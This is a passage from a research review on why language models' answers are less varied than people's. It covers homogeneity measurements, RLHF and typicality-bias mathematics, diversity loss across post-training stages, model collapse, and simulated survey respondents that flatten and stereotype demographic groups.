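| Different ideas, as labelled by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, as separated by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Any two answers from one model (min-p sampling) | 81% | 61% |

A score above 0.8 therefore doesn't prove that two answers share an idea. In the right-hand column, the value in the last row is still two to three times as high as the others, so some repetition remains after this correction. It isn't known how much of this repetition people would also show.

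Another of the original measurements is hard to interpret for the same reason. When Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers to a request and picked out the 50 most similar, those 50 came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own distinct style, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were interchangeable, the 50 would come from about 22 models. Nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 human writers.

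On closer inspection, the example about time also looks different, with one dominant metaphor, many rare ones and no second large group. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models and labelled what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, with some answers offering several metaphors. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of their models, a river appeared in 90.2 per cent and a weaver in 3.3 per cent. Time was also an unusually favourable topic for showing narrow answers, because it produced the least variety within each model of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

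This correction is right, but it does little to help anyone who wants to use the answers as a sample of people, because a set in which nine answers in ten use the same metaphor is less varied than one divided evenly between two. The long tail matters more for remedies, since it shows that models can produce other metaphors without retraining. Schaeffer and colleagues criticize the original paper for calling for changes to training after testing only one alternative sampling method, and they found that rewording the request made the answers more varied.

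They claim only that the published evidence had not settled whether models are as varied as people. Their newer models, some from 2026, also had an average similarity of about 0.8 within each model, so the pattern persisted.

### A comparison with people in thirteen languages

A month later, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) added the missing human answers. It used 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Each prompt has about three answers from different people, and 23 models answered every prompt 50 times.

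| Two answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From two different models | 0.750 |
| From two different people | 0.657 |

This resolves the objection about human answers and most of the objection about the comparison, because the people were also staying on topic, and it doesn't depend on the metaphor about time. It leaves open whether the models repeat ideas or only a way of writing. Davey and colleagues did not sort the answers by idea, so two chatbots that structure their answers in the same way could score as highly similar while recommending different things.

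Davey and colleagues checked some simpler explanations. The gap between one model and a group of people appeared in all 13 languages with two other embedding models, and with a measure that only counts shared sequences of four characters. The models' answers were about four times as long as the people's, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap on the character measure, from 0.141 to 0.138. This is a rough correction for length because it compares the openings of most model answers with human answers that are often complete, and chatbots may well open in formulaic ways. They applied these checks only to answers from the same model, not to the comparison between different models.

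The figure of 0.857 comes from asking one model repeatedly, while 0.657 comes from asking different people once each. Nobody knows how similar a single person's 50 answers would be. This mismatch is a serious problem for a scientist comparing the creativity of a model with that of a person, but the comparison is the right one for a modeller who wants to replace a population with repeated answers from one model. Comparing different models with different people is fairer and roughly halves the gap.

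In Basque, the people's answers resembled one another more than the different models' answers did. The models translated into Basque poorly, and across the other languages too, a model that translated better into a language tended to show a larger gap in it. Davey and colleagues did not manipulate the models' skill, so they do not claim that skill causes the repetition. But poor writing can look like variety. Of the 253 pairs of models, only eight were less alike than the people were, and all eight included one of two very small models that wrote incoherently in languages other than English.

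The study covers only models with public weights, but work on other models suggests the same. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay.

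A single answer from a model may still be about as original as a typical person's. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) cites a comparison of 9,198 people with 215,542 model responses on a test that asks for unrelated words. People did only slightly better on average. Models' answers are also not always too alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' answers are more varied than their target on some datasets.

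### Guessing the commonest answer

One explanation needs almost no assumptions about how language models work. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, imagine a model that must answer for a person whose opinion it doesn't know, and that earns a reward only if its answer matches. Let pᵢ be the share of people who hold opinion i, with opinion 1 the commonest, and let qᵢ be the probability that the model gives that opinion. The chance of a match is then

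U = Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ p₁ Σ qᵢ = p₁

because no share is larger than p₁ and the model's probabilities add up to 1. The model reaches this maximum only by giving opinion 1 every time.

Suppose 80 per cent of people hold one opinion, 15 per cent another and 5 per cent a third. A model that always gives the first opinion matches a randomly chosen person's opinion 80 per cent of the time. A model that gives each opinion in its true proportion matches only 66.5 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05²), so rewarding matches favours the model that misrepresents the population.

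Even a small majority is enough for a model to improve its chance of matching a randomly chosen person by giving the majority view more often. Suppose there are two opinions, and the first is held by a share p₁ of people and given in a share q₁ of answers. The chance of a match changes at a rate of 2p₁ − 1 as q₁ increases, which is positive whenever p₁ is above one half. If opinion is split 51 to 49, answering in those proportions gives a 50.02 per cent chance of a match. Always giving the majority view raises it to 51 per cent, but omits the view held by nearly half the population.

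The proof depends on rewarding only matches. Developers first train a language model on a different score, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Averaged over the population, that score is Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of people who hold opinion i and qᵢ is the probability the model gives it. The score is highest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. A model that put all its probability on the most common opinion would receive an infinite penalty the first time somebody disagreed. Li and colleagues mention both accuracy and likelihood as training goals, but only accuracy leads to their result. Their argument therefore fits the later stages of training, when developers reward whole answers, better than the first stage.

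Li and colleagues contrast this with a more familiar explanation, that the training text is a biased sample. Some people write far more online than others, and some opinions spread further. That could make a model's answers unrepresentative, and also too narrow if the people missing from the text hold unusual views. The two effects can combine, since the text may determine which opinion appears to be the most common while the reward pushes the model towards it.

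### What human feedback does to the probabilities

RLHF trains a model towards answers with a high reward, but developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If π₀ is the starting model's probability for each answer y, π is the new model's, and r is the reward, then training tries to maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

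π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first part does not depend on the new model, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π equals π*.

The penalty prevents the extreme result in Li and colleagues' proof. If the three opinions above earn equal rewards, their shares stay at 80, 15 and 5 per cent. But small differences in reward can have large effects because the formula puts them in an exponent. If β is 0.1 and the reward model scores one of two equally likely answers 0.3 higher than the other, the odds in its favour rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, and the split goes from 50–50 to 95–5.

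Reward models may well give different scores to answers that people consider equally good. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the ratings with the scores of six reward models. The scores followed people's average ratings less closely among answers that people liked about equally. Some of that drop is to be expected, because correlations usually weaken when the ratings span a narrower range. But if a reward model does score equally good answers differently, RLHF will train the language model to strongly prefer the higher-scoring ones. Fitting a single reward to groups who disagree causes a further loss, even if the reward model measures the average preference perfectly.

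Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more systematic cause, which they call typicality bias. They suggest that people who rate answers prefer familiar text, regardless of its quality. A text is familiar, roughly speaking, if the starting model considers it likely, so the reward becomes

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the solution above gives

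π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β)

The starting probabilities are now raised to a power greater than 1. If α equals β, the power is 2. For three equally good answers, the squares of the old shares are 0.64, 0.0225 and 0.0025, and dividing each by their total, 0.665, gives the new shares.

| Power | Commonest answer | Second answer | Rarest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 80% | 15% | 5% |
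| 2 | 96.2% | 3.4% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.02% |

For one-token answers, raising the probabilities to a power of 2 and rescaling them to sum to 1 is the same as using a temperature of 0.5, the setting at which the bus town's commuters almost disappeared.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias mainly with 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. People tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer that was more likely according to an untuned language model. The strength of this tendency, α, was 0.57 when measured with one untuned model and 0.65 with another. Both estimates were statistically significant.

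That is good evidence that raters favour likely text, but weaker evidence of how much variety this removes. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both likelier and more helpful, in which case raters who prefer it are not biased. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so we can't get the power by putting 0.57 straight into the formula. If the bias is real, collecting more ratings from the same raters won't remove it, because that only makes the estimate of their taste more precise.

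Some models' answers have become so concentrated that raising the temperature barely varies them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that, on prompts where every option should be equally likely, models chose the same option in more than 94 per cent of calls. On some prompts, the gap between the scores that determine the probabilities was over 14, which makes the odds more than a million to one. Doubling the temperature to 2 would still leave the odds above a thousand to one. The paper attributes this concentration to the training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

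### Which stage of training removes the variety?

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of diversity at each stage of that training. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage. All the versions start from the same base model, which has learned only to predict text.

The Think version is meant to reason at length before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. Both first go through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They then go through direct preference optimisation, which serves the same purpose as RLHF but trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. The last stage is reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program can check. A third version, RL-Zero, skips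 the first two stages.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. The table shows how much variety changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Imitating examples | Learning from pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
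| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

In both fully trained versions, most of the loss came from imitating examples, before any preference training. The preference stage removed 23 points from Instruct and only 4 from Think, which had little left to lose. A GPT model judged some of the pairs used for Instruct, so human raters' preference for familiar text cannot fully explain even the 23-point loss. Typicality bias is not the main cause here, though it may matter more in models that learn mainly from human ratings.

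The training examples seem to matter. Think learned from about 2.3 million answers written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from the Think model after this stage, then learned from a broader set of examples that came partly from several GPT models. Its variety recovered from 38 to 62 per cent of the base model's before the preference stage reduced it again. The two sets of examples also differed in other ways, such as whether they included reasoning, so breadth may not be the only reason for the recovery. Karouzos and colleagues did rule out reasoning while answering as the cause of the lost variety. When they made the Think models answer without reasoning, accuracy fell on the harder tasks but variety did not return.

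This may also help explain why different companies' models resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues could only speculate about shared data and synthetic text, because most developers don't publish their training data. Olmo's developers do publish theirs, and their examples came from models made by Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because a base model gives many wrong answers that differ from one another. When Karouzos and colleagues compared correct answers alone, 38 per cent of the loss remained on a set of short programming problems and 83 per cent on a test of following precise instructions. Story-writing has no wrong answers to remove, and the effective number of distinct stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A language model acting as judge still preferred the trained models' stories more than 97 per cent of the time, so a developer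 might accept the loss.

Someone simulating a population has more reason to worry, because the Think version lost 78 per cent of the base model's variety on prompts about contested values. But compared with a human population's answers, the base model's own could be too varied or varied in the wrong ways. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which narrows the base model's answers too. Their figures show where variety is lost, but comparisons like Davey and colleagues' are still needed to measure how much is missing relative to people.

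### When models learn from models

Think learned from other models' answers once, whereas Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied a series of models that each learn from the output of the one before. As *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their result, rare events in the original data vanish and the models' behaviour narrows, which researchers call model collapse.

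Sampling alone is enough to cause this narrowing. Suppose 5 of 100 training examples contain a rare answer. A model learns the shares perfectly and generates 100 examples to train its successor, which does the same. The next set will contain five rare answers on average, but it might contain three or eight. If a set ever contains none, no later model will see the rare answer, so it is lost permanently. This happens within ten rounds in about 40 per cent of runs, and eventually in 95 per cent of them. In the other 5 per cent, every example eventually contains the rare answer. Its average share across all the runs stays at 5 per cent, so the loss again can't be seen in the average.

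Real models add errors of their own, since they don't learn the shares perfectly. But keeping the original data changes the outcome. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, set out the two cases for a model that fits a bell curve to its data. If each round's output replaces the previous data, the variance shrinks to zero. If each round's output joins a growing pile that still includes the original data, a result by Kazdan and colleagues shows that the expected share of the variance that survives in the long run is

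sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

where n is the number of examples added per round, and π here is the ordinary 3.14. With 10 examples a round, about 84 per cent of the variance survives. With 200 it is more than 99 per cent, even though the real examples become a tiny fraction of the pile.

This is a strong reply to the idea that training on synthetic data must end in collapse, but it has limits. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) notes that the existing proofs of stability rely on adding to the original real data and on models with a simple mathematical form. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that earlier work found the outcome depends on the quality of the first model, the proportion of real data kept, and how the amount of training data changes. Synthetic data can also threaten performance as well as variety, and *Context Collapse*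 cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow.

Developers usually select a model's better outputs for training, and Qiao and colleagues prove that this selection can bring collapse back. Their example is a hospital that cannot share its records, so it compares synthetic patient records with its real ones and keeps the closest matches. Synthetic records of patients the hospital seldom treats look like errors, so it discards them. If each round keeps only the outputs nearest to some ideal, the variance falls to zero, quickly at first and then slowly, even when all the original data stay in the training set.

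The same mathematics applies when a developer keeps the outputs people like best, so a preference for typical text could narrow a model through this selection as well as through RLHF. The proof assumes bell curves and a single ideal, so it does not cover a selection rule that deliberately keeps unusual examples. None of this work measures how much recycled text has already narrowed today's chatbots. The Olmo results are better evidence about current models, but they cover only one round of imitation rather than a long chain.

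Repeated training on generated output can also damage a group without reducing its numbers. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained image generators on a mixture of real pictures of clothing and the previous generator's output. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 per cent of their original share. Random disturbances to the recycled images can change other items just enough for them to be classified as bags, while making the actual bags look less typical.

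These were small image models, and nobody has shown the same effect in text. If it does occur there, a researcher would have to check whether the model's minority-opinion answers still resemble what people in the minority say, because counting those answers alone would not reveal the effect.

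## Are simulated survey respondents too alike or too stereotyped?

The experiments with repeated answers gave the models no persona. Adding one should make the answers more varied, because a model may answer differently when the prompt describes a retired farmer than when it describes a student. Researchers who have tested personas on surveys seem to disagree about what goes wrong. Some report that simulated members of a group are too alike, and others that simulated groups are too different from one another.

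### The first silicon samples

Argyle and colleagues introduced this method, which they called "silicon sampling", in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They took real participants in the American National Election Studies and turned details such as race, gender, age, party and ideology into a short first-person backstory for each one. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, then answered as that person, for example by choosing a presidential candidate.

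Basing the backstories on a survey gives the simulated sample the right mix of people, but the model must also have learned how each kind of person tends to think, including combinations such as female Republicans. Argyle and colleagues called this "algorithmic fidelity" and reported compelling evidence that GPT-3 had it for American politics. Li and colleagues point out that this evidence came mainly from broad groups, such as everyone of one race or party. A model that is accurate for a broad group can still be wrong about smaller groups within it.

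Later tests were less encouraging. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues, in which simulated respondents' average opinions were close to the survey's but their individual answers varied too little. Regression coefficients, which estimate how much an answer changes with one characteristic when the others stay the same, often differed markedly from those for real people, and some had the opposite sign. An analyst using simulated answers could get the average right and still conclude that support for a policy rises with age when it falls.

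In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson ran studies with four models and 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They concluded that the models both misportrayed groups and flattened them, making their members seem more alike than they are. They also warned that naming someone's identity in a prompt can essentialise it, which means treating it as what determines the person's views.

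Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that the polling company Gallup has begun researching whether it could use simulated respondents in its business. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a stake in whether simulated respondents can replace them.

### Abortion and immigration

Li and colleagues tested for flattening with two multiple-choice questions from the 2020 election survey, one about abortion law and one about policy towards unauthorised immigrants. They wrote a persona for each of the 395 combinations of sex, race, education and religion in their data. They used the probabilities the models assigned to each option, so the results don't depend on random sampling. The table shows how many of the 395 groups were nearly unanimous, with less than 5 per cent of answers differing from the group's most common one.

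| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | Nearly all |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | Nearly all |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | Nearly all |

About 55 per cent of real respondents would have let unauthorised immigrants stay and eventually become citizens if they met certain requirements. Another 17 per cent would have let them do so without penalties, 15 per cent preferred a temporary work programme, and 12 per cent would have made them felons and deported them. Each model matched people's answers about 55 per cent of the time, roughly the same as a program that always gave the first answer.

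The human figures in the table are probably too high. The 6,475 respondents averaged about 16 per group, and a group with one member is always unanimous. On abortion, the chance that two answers from the same group match is 70 per cent if every group counts equally, but 44 per cent if groups are weighted by size. The models' lack of variety is therefore probably worse than it appears in the table.

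The abortion results also changed with the amount of detail in the persona. When the persona gave at most sex, race and education, GPT-4 and Llama 405B most often answered that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion, as did half of the real respondents. When Li and colleagues added religion, the most common answer became that the law should permit abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger, which just 23 per cent of real respondents chose. This shift couldn't happen in a real survey, because recording people's religion doesn't change how many of them support abortion.

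### Competing with a lookup table

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined how much such labels affect a model's answers. The researchers tested four models on ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Each prompt listed a real respondent's demographic details and asked for that person's answer. The American profiles included political views and party, and the international ones included country and education.

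The models were compared with a demographic lookup table built from half of the survey's respondents. The table lists the most common answer for each combination of details, such as degree, race, sex and political views, and gives that answer for anyone in the other half with the same details. If a combination has fewer than 20 people, the table uses a broader group.

No model was more accurate than the table. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9 per cent of the time, and the models were right between 49.6 and 58.7 per cent of the time. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8 per cent of the time and the best model 24.9 per cent. Exact matching is a harsh test there because many of the international questions have ten possible answers. The gap was much smaller when measured by average distance from the correct answer, with the best model missing by 1.83 points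 and the table by 1.74.

The comparison slightly favors the table, because it contains real answers to the same questions, which somebody planning a survey on a new subject would not have. Scoring by accuracy also rewards a method for giving each group's most common answer. The table does this, so it removes all the variety within groups. But the result still undermines the idea that a model adds information about individuals beyond their demographics.

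### How much does a label explain?

Eta-squared, written η², is the between-group term in the law of total variance, as a share of the total:

η² = Var(E[Y | G]) / Var(Y)

This measure is 0 if every group has the same average answer and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within a group gives the same answer. For the two types in the bus town, it was nearly 0.94.

Chen and colleagues calculated η² for people and for each model, then subtracted the human value from the model's. A positive difference indicates over-determination, meaning that a group label predicts the model's answers better than it predicts real people's views.

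The most striking example is confidence in banks. Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' answers, but up to about 67 per cent in a model's. Among real people, the share with a great deal of confidence ranges only from 13 to 24 per cent across seven political categories, so the simulation shows a political divide that barely exists. On whether men should work while women look after the home, political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in people's answers and 60 to 69 per cent in the models'.

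The typical difference is much smaller. This table gives the median excess in percentage points, when each model gave a single answer.

| Model | US survey | World survey |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.8 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 13.6 |

Some of these smaller excesses may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from the whole survey, but the model figures from only about 100 respondents per question. In a random sample of 100 people, a label with seven categories and no real effect will still appear to explain about 6 per cent of the variance. Their confidence intervals don't remove this bias, because they were calculated by resampling the same respondents. But chance cannot plausibly explain a figure of 67 per cent.

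Chen and colleagues also asked how often a company or campaign would pick the wrong group if it used the simulation to find the one with the strongest views on a question. With Sonnet 4.6, it would pick the wrong group in 50 per cent of the American cases and 72 per cent of the international ones. The typical simulated gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times as large as the gap in the American data and 2.5 times as large as the gap in the international data.

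These figures also need to be compared with small samples of real people. Suppose 98 people fall evenly into seven groups and everyone has a 20 per cent chance of giving a particular answer. The highest and lowest groups will differ by more than 25 percentage points on average, though the true gap is zero. A survey of 100 people would therefore often identify the wrong group too, and Chen and colleagues do not report how often. The mistake also matters little if the groups hardly differ. Their more extreme cases are harder to dismiss. For example, views on the government's responsibility to provide for people differed by less than 5 points between education levels among real people, but by 74 points in Sonnet's answers.

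### How both errors can happen at once

Over-determination and flattening can easily occur together if flattening means making the members of each group resemble one another. They are opposites, as Chen and colleagues present them, only if it means making different groups resemble one another.

Suppose a town has 100 homeowners and 100 tenants, and each rates a proposed tram from 0 to 10.

| | Homeowners | Tenants |
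|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 50 answer 1, 50 answer 7 | 50 answer 3, 50 answer 9 |
| Simulated answers | 50 answer 1, 50 answer 3 | 50 answer 7, 50 answer 9 |

Both versions have 50 people at each of 1, 3, 7 and 9, so the simulation has the right average, 5, and the right variance, 10. But the standard deviation within each group has fallen from 3 to 1, and the gap between the groups' averages has grown from 2 points to 6. Housing explains 90 per cent of the variance among the simulated residents, compared with 10 per cent among the real ones.

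If any answer above 5 counts as support, half of the homeowners and half of the tenants want the tram. In the simulation, all the tenants want it and none of the homeowners do. A researcher who measured the spread within groups would correctly report that the simulated people were too alike, and one who measured the gap between groups would correctly report that they were too stereotyped.

A model could make simulated respondents both too alike and too stereotyped by giving the most common answer for every persona, which is the strategy that maximises matches in Li and colleagues' proof. If 51 per cent of one group and 49 per cent of another would say yes to a proposal, everyone in the first simulated group would say yes and everyone in the second would say no. This would widen the gap between the groups from 2 percentage points to 100 and remove all disagreement within each group.

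The same strategy can also erase a real difference between two groups when their majorities agree. If 60 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of another would say yes, everybody in both simulated groups says yes, and the 30-point gap disappears. When the majorities disagree, the strategy widens the gap.

### Splitting the variation among 14,000 Europeans

The clearest evidence for both errors comes from Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona had 31 details: the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances, and 21 answers about their values, such as how much following rules matters to them. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 other questions from the survey as each persona.

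Suchecki and Florès used a statistical model to predict each answer from the persona, and tested it on respondents they had left out when fitting it. They used the same method for the people and for both language models, which avoids the small-sample problem in Chen and colleagues' comparison. The table gives every figure as a percentage of the variance among real people.

| | Explained by the persona | Left over | Total |
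|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.2% | 80.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7% | 25.5% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.8% | 14.7% | 61.5% |

The total variation in Gemini's answers is not far below the human level, so a check on the overall spread would find only a modest problem. But the persona explains more than three times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and the differences between respondents with similar personas are about two-thirds smaller. GPT-5-mini's answers vary less than Gemini's overall, and even less among respondents with similar personas.

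Some of the variation in people's answers that the persona doesn't explain comes from random errors, such as misreading a question, which a simulation doesn't need to reproduce. If half of the variation in people's answers were error, the persona would explain 38 per cent of the rest. It explains 70 per cent of the variation in Gemini's answers and 73 per cent in GPT-5-mini's, so error alone can't account for the difference.

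The models also relied heavily on persona details that resembled the question. Among people, country best predicted how responsible they felt for reducing climate change, and how much they cared about nature accounted for 25 per cent of the predictable variation. In GPT-5-mini's answers, caring about nature accounted for 62 per cent. Real people's opinions follow much less closely from their stated values, although the model's guess seems sensible given the persona. The prompt always listed the values last, just before the question, and a different order might have reduced their influence.

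Gemini's simulated answers varied more than real people's on six of the 15 questions, including trust in others and whether children should learn obedience. On the obedience question, the variation explained by the persona was 1.22 times the total variation among people.

The US polling organisation Pew Research Center found a similar combination of errors. Its simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups, and to nearly all give the same answer to some questions (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

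### Too loyal to their party

In a real population, a person's view on climate policy only weakly predicts their view on veterans' health care. Bang and colleagues tested whether this was also true of simulated Americans. They gave three models personas based on respondents' age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and compared the models' answers with those of people in three US surveys. In the table, 1 is the human level, and a range shows the results for different surveys.

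| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.6 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 |
| Standard deviation within parties | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |

Every model overstated the differences between the parties and made members of the same party too alike. Two separate samples of real people differed by at most 8 per cent on the correlations and 20 per cent on the share explained by party, so sampling error is far too small to explain these results.

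The correlations are high because party explains so much of the variation in opinion. Suppose there are two parties, party explains the same share of variance on two issues, and nothing else connects the issues. The correlation between people's opinions on them then equals that share. If the share rises from 10 to 50 per cent, the correlation rises from 0.1 to 0.5, even between issues such as climate policy and veterans' health care, whose only connection is that both are political.

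Suchecki and Florès found the same problem outside American party politics. They summarised the correlations among their 15 questions with a measure that would be 15 if all the answers were unrelated and 1 if they were perfectly correlated. It was 9.7 for people but only 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. The models received each question separately, with no record of their earlier answers, so the stronger correlations did not come from keeping answers consistent within a conversation.

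Bang and colleagues describe the simulated public as a population of ideologues. They note that in real surveys, consistent ideology is concentrated among people who follow politics closely, and most others form their opinions issue by issue. A simulation without this second group could be badly misleading about which arguments might persuade someone to disagree with their own party.

### Groups that hardly differ

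Over-determination doesn't occur on every question. In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked three models for opinions that people with particular demographic details might hold on 16 questions about gender, politics and religion from the World Values Survey. On half of the questions, the models kept giving the same view whatever the details were. For example, they always supported the government's right to use video surveillance in public places.

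Yu and colleagues attribute this to human feedback that entrenched certain views, but they did not compare models before and after training on that feedback. Their count also comes from a manual reading of the opinions that the models generated as background for an answer, so it isn't directly comparable with the measurements of variance above.

Suchecki and Florès found that 55 per cent of the people in their sample were hardly or not at all interested in politics, compared with 5 per cent of Gemini's simulated respondents and 8 per cent of GPT-5-mini's. GPT-5-mini answered "Quite interested" 89 per cent of the time. The persona explained only about a quarter as much variation as it did among people, because the simulated answers varied so little.

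GPT-5-mini concentrated its answers on "quite interested", an answer given by 33 per cent of the real respondents, slightly fewer than the 35 per cent who were hardly interested. Always giving the most common answer could make groups too alike in this way, but it can't be the whole explanation here.

Researchers therefore can't correct a simulation by shrinking every gap between groups by the same amount. That would improve the results for confidence in banks but worsen those for political interest.

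### Can an accurate total hide the errors?

The tram example shows that even a perfect total can hide both errors, and something similar happens with real models. GPT-5-mini's average for life satisfaction was 0.02 standard deviations from the human average. But the persona explained more variation in the simulated answers than in people's answers, and 42 per cent of the simulated respondents gave the same answer, compared with 27 per cent of people.

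Bang and colleagues tested this more directly by adjusting the simulated answers so that the total for every question matched the survey. On one of their surveys, the adjustment lowered the correlation between opinions on unrelated issues from 1.73 to 1.54 times the human level for one open model, and from 2.80 to 2.43 times for the other. Chen and colleagues likewise found that asking a model for probabilities instead of one answer made the totals much more accurate but left clear over-determination.

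Simulated surveys also often get the overall results wrong. Across all 15 European questions, simulated averages typically differed from the real ones by 0.44 standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that simulated surveys estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

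To find errors that the national figure hides, a pollster would need to know how real people in each group answered and how much they disagreed with each other. A recent survey with the same questions would provide this information, but if she has one, she has less need for the simulation.

### Do newer or larger models do better?

Larger models have not solved the problem so far. Chen and colleagues found that the larger model in each family had a higher median excess on both surveys. Li and colleagues found that the smallest Llama model gave more varied answers on immigration than the larger ones did. But the small models were not better simulations overall. Llama 3.1 8B was much less accurate than the other models on Chen and colleagues' American questions, and some of its variety may have been error.

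GPT-6.1-Sol, which Bang and colleagues queried in October 2026, is one of the newest models in any of these tests, and it had the most extreme results on every measure in their table. But they tested it on only one survey, and it answered all of a persona's questions in a single call, while for the two open models they read the probabilities for each answer. Putting the questions together could have made GPT-6.1-Sol's answers more consistent. A fair test of whether newer models are worse would ask every model the questions in the same way.

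*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a faster and a slower way of generating simulated respondents with OpenAI's GPT 5.4. The faster method was at least as good, but samples from both differed meaningfully from human samples. More reasoning may not help much either. Suchecki and Florès cite a Pew finding that simulated answers matched people's about equally often at low, medium and high reasoning settings.

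*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models of very different sizes with a large US political survey. It found substantial differences in performance between the models and weaknesses in their results for subgroups.

A more capable model may be better at working out what a typical conservative or nurse would say. That would improve its guesses about the average member of a group, but not about which conservatives disagree with the others. Suchecki and Florès tested two models and found that both matched the group average better than they matched individuals. The simulated answers correlated with the estimated average answer for people with the same persona at 0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini, compared with only 0.44 for real people's answers. But the simulated answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the people they were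 supposed to represent.

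## What does training on one pooled preference do to minorities?

A model that plays a persona often gives the majority view of the persona's group. A chatbot without a persona answers everyone, and has usually learned from the pooled choices of many raters. If those raters disagree for lasting reasons, training can produce a model that almost never gives the answer some of them want.

### Fitting one score to everybody's choices

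To fit the reward model used in RLHF, developers usually link each answer's score, r, to raters' choices between pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

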